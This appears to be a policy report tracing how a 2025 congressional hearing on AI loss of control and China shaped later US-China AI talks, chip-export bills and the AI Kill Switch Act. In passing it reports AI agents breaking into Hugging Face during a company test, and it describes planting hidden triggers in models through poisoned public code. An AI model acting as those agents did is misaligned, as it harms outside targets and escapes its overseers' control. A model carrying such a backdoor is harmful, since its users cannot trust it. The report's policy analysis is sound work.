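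The dialogue's name is misleading because "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. The dialogue is not specifically about the superintelligence that Beall wanted to discuss with China. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

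The incident channel is the closest thing to an official answer to Jill Tokuda's question about what would happen if China lost control of its own systems. It would let China and the United States warn each other. But two months after the announcement, the governments had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

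Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and Trump named super intelligence as an area for more cooperation. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump also used the trip to oppose global regulation of AI. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described the arguments over AI chips as unresolved. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

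After Shenzhen, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", as AsiaOne reported. This sounded like the most important result, but Xinhua's account doesn't mention a military agreement, so the two governments may not describe their commitment in the same way. The commitment would extend a narrower promise from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

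### Moulton's question, seventeen months later

When Seth Moulton asked what an agreement on military AI must contain, Mahnken offered no norms because he thought any agreement was far off. Moulton then asked for first steps, and Mahnken said the United States should lead its allies and other like-minded countries towards a democratic approach. That might well produce good rules among allies, but it did not address China, which Moulton had just told him was "the concern".

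In his written reply to Moulton, Clark supported a norm that humans should take part in high-risk decisions. His suggestions for establishing it mostly repeated his earlier requests to Congress. He thought chip controls would preserve America's "bargaining position", but he did not suggest bargaining with China.

If Bessent's account is accurate, the two presidents accepted roughly Clark's norm for military AI fourteen months after he wrote that reply. Mahnken underestimated how soon this could happen. His uncertainty about AI is a good reason not to write detailed rules too early, but governments can agree that a person must make the decision even if they can't predict what AI will be able to do. The norm also addresses Mahnken's fear that Chinese commanders would let algorithms decide for them.

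But he was right that a real agreement was far off. A promise to involve humans is very hard to check. The same drone can wait for an officer's approval or fire by itself, depending on its software, and an officer who approves every recommendation in two seconds is not really making the decisions. The promise also covers only military decisions, so it would not apply to agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face, which belonged to a company running a test.

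### What an agreement would have to check

If the two countries agreed that nobody would train a model above a certain size without inspection, they would first have to find the large training runs. President Biden's 2023 executive order told companies to report any that used more than 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip at the time, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40 per cent of that. One chip would then perform about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 29,000 chips. With cooling, they would draw roughly 40 megawatts of electricity.

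A data centre that size is hard to hide from satellites, and each country can already look for one without the other's permission. But if a company spread the work over ten sites, each would have only about 2,900 chips and draw 4 megawatts, less than many ordinary data centres use. Better algorithms would also make detection harder. If the computing power needed for a given result halved every year, after three years about 3,600 chips could do what had taken 29,000.

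Inspectors would therefore need to know where the chips are, and nobody knows that now. Beall said smugglers moved 100,000 chips into China in 2024. That would be enough for three such runs, though the chips were not all the same model or in the same place. If American officials couldn't keep track of those chips while trying to stop the smuggling, they would have little reason to trust the number China declared.

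Finding the chips would still not show what they were being used for, because training a new model and running an old one can look much the same from outside the building. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training, and the chips would keep a record that made these copies hard to fake. An inspector could then repeat a short, randomly chosen stretch of the training and check that it led from one saved copy to the next. This would take far less computing than repeating the whole run. But the inspector would need access to the model and its training data, which are the company's most valuable secrets, and no two governments have tried the method on each other's data centres.

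Evaluations are easier to check when a company publishes its weights. Anthropic and CAISI tested DeepSeek's models without asking China, and the Shanghai laboratory tested American ones. Neither government can do this with models the other country's companies keep private, which are likely to include the most capable ones. Sharing tests would conflict with Clark's wish to keep them confidential, but the two countries could exchange methods, as Bessent expects, and keep the questions secret.

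Governments can warn each other about incidents without inspectors, which helps explain why the two governments started there. But a government can only report incidents it knows about. Before OpenAI and Anthropic noticed their own models' break-ins, an incident channel to Beijing would have carried no warning of them, even if everyone had been honest.

The countries would also have to agree on what to limit. According to Clark, DeepSeek's founder had said Chinese labs needed up to four times as much computing power as American ones to get the same results. If that were still true, an equal cap on computing power would leave the United States with better models, and China would have good reason to refuse it. A cap on what models can do would be fairer, but inspectors would find capabilities harder to measure than computing power.

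Clark mentioned verification once in his written answers, when he wanted Congress to give more money to the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls, partly so that it could "verify future agreements". The bureau's knowledge of where chips go would be useful. But China is unlikely to open its data centres to inspectors unless the United States does the same. The committee, which had spent the morning on Chinese theft of American technology, would then have to accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

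## What Congress did afterwards

If talking about China helped members of Congress take loss of control seriously, bills about it should have followed the hearing. Members should have pursued little besides measures against China if the talk instead turned their worry about AI into a worry about China. By early December 2026, members of both parties had proposed bills about AI that escapes human control, including one with Nathaniel Moran as a sponsor, but none had become law. Three bills to keep American chips and chipmaking tools out of China were about to go into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

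### What became of the hearing's proposals

Members and witnesses had asked for six measures that needed a new law, including the permanent authority for CAISI that Jack Clark requested in his written answers.

| Proposal | Who raised it | Main target | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Act | Krishnamoorthi | Loss of control | Apparently never introduced |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi | Chinese and Russian AI | Still in a House committee in September |
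| Chip Security Act | Moolenaar | Chip smuggling | Due to go into the defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Beall | Chinese use of chips through the cloud | Passed the House; similar language due to go into the defence bill |
| Permanent authority for CAISI | Clark | Testing of all kinds | In a House draft from June; not law |
| Classified tests for loss of control | Beall | Loss of control and weaponization | Similar programme in a 2025 Senate bill; not law |

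Raja Krishnamoorthi's AGI Safety Act was the only bill on loss of control announced at the hearing. *You Get to Help the AGI Safety Act in Congress*, a LessWrong post about the announcement, noted that he had not introduced it yet, and no bill of that name seems to have followed. By April 2026, Ro Khanna had replaced him as the committee's ranking member.

The No Adversarial AI Act was ready on the day of the hearing. U.S. Congress' *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) lists Darin LaHood and Ritchie Torres as sponsors alongside the committee's two leaders, and AIP's *No Adversarial AI Act of 2025* dates a Senate version to the same day. But the House bill was still in the Oversight Committee more than a year later, according to the bill tracker PolicySoup's *No Adversarial AI Act*. Congress did pass a narrower ban in December 2025, when its defence law for 2026 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's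 AI from its systems.

The Chip Security Act, which predated the hearing, got further. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with Moolenaar and LaHood among the first cosponsors, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. A criminal case had helped the bill advance. The week before the vote, prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported.

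The bill had also become less strict and slower to take effect. At the hearing, Moolenaar described it as requiring location verification. Rehman (2026) found in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that, in the version the committee approved, location checks were only one of about four methods the Commerce Department could choose from. Another was "periodic" inspection, which gives a smuggler time to move the chips back before the inspector arrives. Commerce would have up to a year to impose the requirement. If the final text keeps that deadline and becomes law this winter, tracking could start in the winter of 2027, about a year after Clark expected powerful AI.

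CAISI had few staff for the work it had been given. In April 2026 Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, told the Select Committee that the centre had received $30 million in total since 2023, one-eleventh of what Britain had committed to its equivalent (Mahmood, 2026, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*). He said it had 20 to 30 full-time employees and that two government documents from 2025 had given it at least 21 tasks, about one per employee. He suggested that Congress authorise the centre and give it $50 million to $100 million a year. In June a House draft, the Great American AI Act, proposed to establish CAISI in law, according to a report carried by ArcaMax.

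### The vote on state AI laws

On 1 July 2025, six days after the hearing, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws from the tax and spending bill. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

At the hearing, Seth Moulton said he hoped Clark's support for keeping state laws as an option would "inform our colleagues' votes". There is no sign that Clark's support changed any senator's vote. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort to strike the clause, said it could let big technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". Some Republicans had turned against the clause before the hearing. In early June, Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said she had not known it was in the bill when she voted for it, and that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years.

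The lopsided result also makes the Senate look more united than it was. Blackburn had been negotiating a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter. When that deal collapsed, Cruz and other supporters gave up and voted with her. A vote to strike the clause is therefore weak evidence of a senator's views on AI, and even weaker evidence that the senator feared losing control of it.

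The Great American AI Act revived the idea of overriding state AI laws. In Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward*, J.B. Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen objected that states had led the response to harm from AI and that Congress was "proposing to take those tools away". None of the three main federal bills of late 2026 would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

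### Chips

The hearing had little influence even on chip controls, the subject that members cared about most. Nearly everyone who spoke about chips wanted tighter controls, but within three weeks, in July 2025, the Trump administration loosened them by saying it would license Nvidia's H20 for China. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25 per cent.

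The administration and the committee both wanted to beat China but disagreed about whether selling it chips would help. Congress responded to the H200 decision with the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would limit such sales. The Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill, which Moolenaar cosponsored, on 21 January 2026, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026). Later that year, Foreign Affairs approved more bills on China, including one against the theft of American AI models and one to reward people who report export violations, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*.

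Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that by July 2026 supporters were trying to add three of the chip bills to the defence bill, and that Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, removed the last obstacle by supporting the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

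Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, explains what the three bills would do:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' use of such chips in overseas data centres, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
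- The Chip Security Act would require tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the Dutch and Japanese machines that make advanced chips, after giving those countries 150 days to adopt similar rules.

The executive branch had meanwhile acted on Mark Beall's complaint about cloud access, a gap he had told Ashley Hinson was one of two urgent problems to fix. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule closes much of the gap, but an administration can withdraw a rule as quickly as this one reversed its position on the H20, so members who want the controls to last still have a reason to put them in law.

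The hearing's most popular idea took almost a year and a half to get this far. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to keep a similar bill out of the defence package. By November 2026, Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* described a "bipartisan eruption of anti-Nvidia sentiment" in Congress. The smuggling cases and the sale of better chips to China are a likelier cause of that anger than the June 2025 hearing.

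The chip bills could still help prevent loss of control, since a bigger lead would give American companies more time to make their systems safe. But none of the three bills, as Faisal describes them, would require a company to spend any of that time on safety.

### Bills about AI that escapes control

The bill closest to Beall's request was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced on 29 September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and fine developers at least $1 million a day for releasing one of the most advanced systems without taking part. The programme would offer classified testing and measure, among other things, the chance of losing control of a system and of foreign adversaries weaponizing it.

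The bill closely resembles Beall's request for classified tests of "loss of control risk and weaponization risk". However, Hawley and Blumenthal had been working on AI together since 2023, when they led the subcommittee that heard Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell warn about loss of control, and they had already proposed licences for powerful models. Beall's organisation was also lobbying members of Congress in private, so he could have influenced the bill without any senator watching the hearing.

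Congress did enact one measure about AGI. The defence law for 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, told the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to study which technologies could lead to AGI, how America's adversaries are pursuing it, and how the Pentagon should govern such systems if it adopts them. The measure is modest, since the committee will write a report and can't stop anyone from building AGI. But it supports the view that national security concerns can get AGI measures passed, since this one was part of a defence bill and the committee's job includes studying rival countries.

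The same law directed the Pentagon to develop security standards for AI but set no deadline. Mahmood told the Select Committee four months later that the Pentagon had not published them and that they would cover only its contractors.

Moran's bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, went much further. He and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to do so. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the incidents that would allow such an order include a "loss-of-control event" and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage.

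The bill would generally cover systems built with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. A company that ignored an emergency shutdown order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). That is about 15 times the daily revenue from those systems for a company that just meets the threshold, but only about 15 per cent of it for a company earning $50 billion a year from them. The fine alone might therefore not persuade the largest companies to comply.

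A shutdown order also helps only if someone knows it is needed. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face before anyone who could have stopped them realised they needed to. The bill would require companies to report certain incidents and preserve records of them, which would help investigators afterwards, but companies can report only the incidents they notice. A kill switch also wouldn't reach copies of a model that other people had already downloaded.

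By December there were also three broader proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer.

| Proposal | Main sponsor | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, a California Democrat | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
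| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Has one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended actions that harm third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Trahan had first introduced the FRONTIER Act with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, as part of their earlier draft. That version required independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

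The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the danger that Moran described in 2025, because it could limit the growth of capabilities while a company was still using a model to build its successor. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to come into force, so they would begin in mid-2028 even if Congress passed it immediately. Clark had estimated a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI would fully train its own successor by the end of that year.

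Some members backed the Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act, which would forbid anyone to develop or deploy AI that surpasses human intelligence, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. A ban fits Beall's claim that nobody can win the race to superintelligence, but he had asked the Select Committee only for tests and a possible dialogue with China.

### How the committee remembered the hearing

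*The U.S. Must Win the AI Race* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025) summarises an eight-part plan for AI that Moolenaar sent the Commerce Department two days after the hearing. He wanted no more than 49 per cent of America's advanced computing power to be overseas, and no more than 10 per cent in countries that are not treaty allies. Companies would train all the most advanced models in the United States and keep Chinese equipment out of their data centres.

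The letter mentioned one catastrophic risk, the misuse of AI by terrorists. Moolenaar warned that AI could give them "step-by-step instructions for constructing bioweapons", so that they would not need trained experts. He was worried about who China might share its technology with. Neither the quoted part of the letter nor the eight-part summary mentions a system that disobeys its makers, although both of the committee's leaders had just heard about one. Moolenaar had announced the plan at a conference earlier that month, so it was not a response to the hearing.

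Ten months later, André Carson recalled the hearing when he opened another hearing on AI. In *Transcript of Representative André Carson's Opening Statement*, he called the earlier hearing "very important" and said it had shown how much was at stake in the AI competition with China, but he did not mention loss of control. He said that people would face censorship and surveillance if Chinese models won, and that America would fall behind in manufacturing and biotechnology. Keeping the lead, he said, would let Americans choose their own rules, including protections for workers and civil rights.

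Carson accurately described a large part of the hearing, and he had asked about propaganda and deepfakes himself. Moran or Jill Tokuda may have remembered it differently. But Carson was leading for the Democrats that day, as Krishnamoorthi had in 2025, and he repeated only part of Krishnamoorthi's warning about American and Chinese AI, the part about China.

In 2025, Neal Dunn had asked whether Chinese AI could enter a sleeper mode. At the April hearing, "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", Mahmood warned instead that Chinese operatives might plant hidden triggers in American models by tampering with their training text. A lone Western researcher had already planted one in DeepSeek's R1, at almost no cost, by putting manipulated text in public code repositories. In another experiment, as few as 250 malicious documents created a hidden trigger in a model.

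That is a serious threat to American systems, and a company that learned to find triggers planted by China might also get better at finding unintended faults. The extra money Mahmood requested for CAISI could help in the same way. But he described the centre as a possible "first line of defense" against China, so Congress might fund it to look for Chinese sabotage and leave out the tests Clark wanted for blackmail and similar behaviour.

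On 25 June 2026, exactly a year after Clark testified, the committee met to discuss Chinese spying and influence in American states and cities. Neither Moolenaar nor Khanna raised loss of control in his opening remarks, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *China's Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States* (2026). Khanna mentioned AI only to point out how many of America's leading researchers are of Chinese origin. Jason Smith of Missouri, a guest, accused groups with Chinese funding of protesting against data centres to hold back American AI.

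On the day of the April hearing, a House Oversight subcommittee also discussed AI and catastrophe at a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power", with Beall among the guests. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Dave Min, reports that Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether people in the AI race might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told the members he didn't think AI would kill them, but that the government should "seriously fund" safety research. Many members were worried about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newly announced Mythos model.

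### What caused the later bills

The AI Kill Switch Act has the clearest connection to the hearing, where Moran asked Beall about AI that does its own research. Thirteen months later, Moran introduced the bill to keep AI under human control, and Beall endorsed it. Beall said, "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." Clark had made a similar argument to Dusty Johnson about seat belts.

Moran also came to talk about AI differently. In 2025 he thought America would win if the government would "just get out of the way". *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes him as saying that stewardship means making sure people "keep the capability to control the technology we build".

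But Moran was already worried about AI that does its own research when he arrived at the hearing, so his interest can't have begun there. Lieu was not on the panel that questioned Clark and Beall. Moran and Lieu's announcement doesn't cite the hearing, and their staff have not publicly traced the bill to it. The announcement cites two events from 2026. One was OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. In the other, Lieu said, the Commerce Department had "awkwardly" used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because they were so good at hacking.

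The second event is an odd result of Congress's priorities. The government had spent years developing legal powers to keep American technology from China. When it wanted to restrict two American models, it had no law written for that purpose, so it used one of those powers.

News of the OpenAI incident cannot have prompted Lieu and Moran to write their bill, although it got the bill more attention. Their draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and eight days before OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026). The alarm about Mythos that spring could have prompted them, as could worries either of them already had. In August Lieu said that hacks by AI agents were the reason to pass the bill that year, according to the Office of Rep. Ted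 Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

The hearing is an even weaker explanation for most of the other measures. The Chip Security Act, the Remote Access Security Act and Moolenaar's plan all came before it. Trahan, Obernolte and Schiff took no part in it, and they put forward their bills after a year in which AI agents had broken into real companies and Anthropic itself had asked for mandatory tests. AI-assisted cyberattacks were also rising in the autumn of 2026, so members had plenty of reasons to want a law apart from the hearing.

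In 2026, members also raised loss of control without talking about China. Lieu and Moran's announcement doesn't mention China, though it had a Republican sponsor. Casar and colleagues didn't mention it either when they wrote to the Speaker that Congress had "completely failed to respond" to the threats from AI. All 19 signers were Democrats, however, and their letter also covered unemployment. The Trump administration was still arguing that heavy restrictions would hurt America's competitiveness. Republicans who wanted new rules therefore had a reason to present them as good for American AI, as Beall did when he endorsed the kill switch.

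The hearing may have helped Moran decide to act, or given Beall an ally he could return to when there was a bill to support. Emails between their offices, early drafts of the bill or an interview with Moran could show whether it did. Evidence from before April 2026 would be most useful, because in that month Mythos gave members of both parties a new reason to worry.
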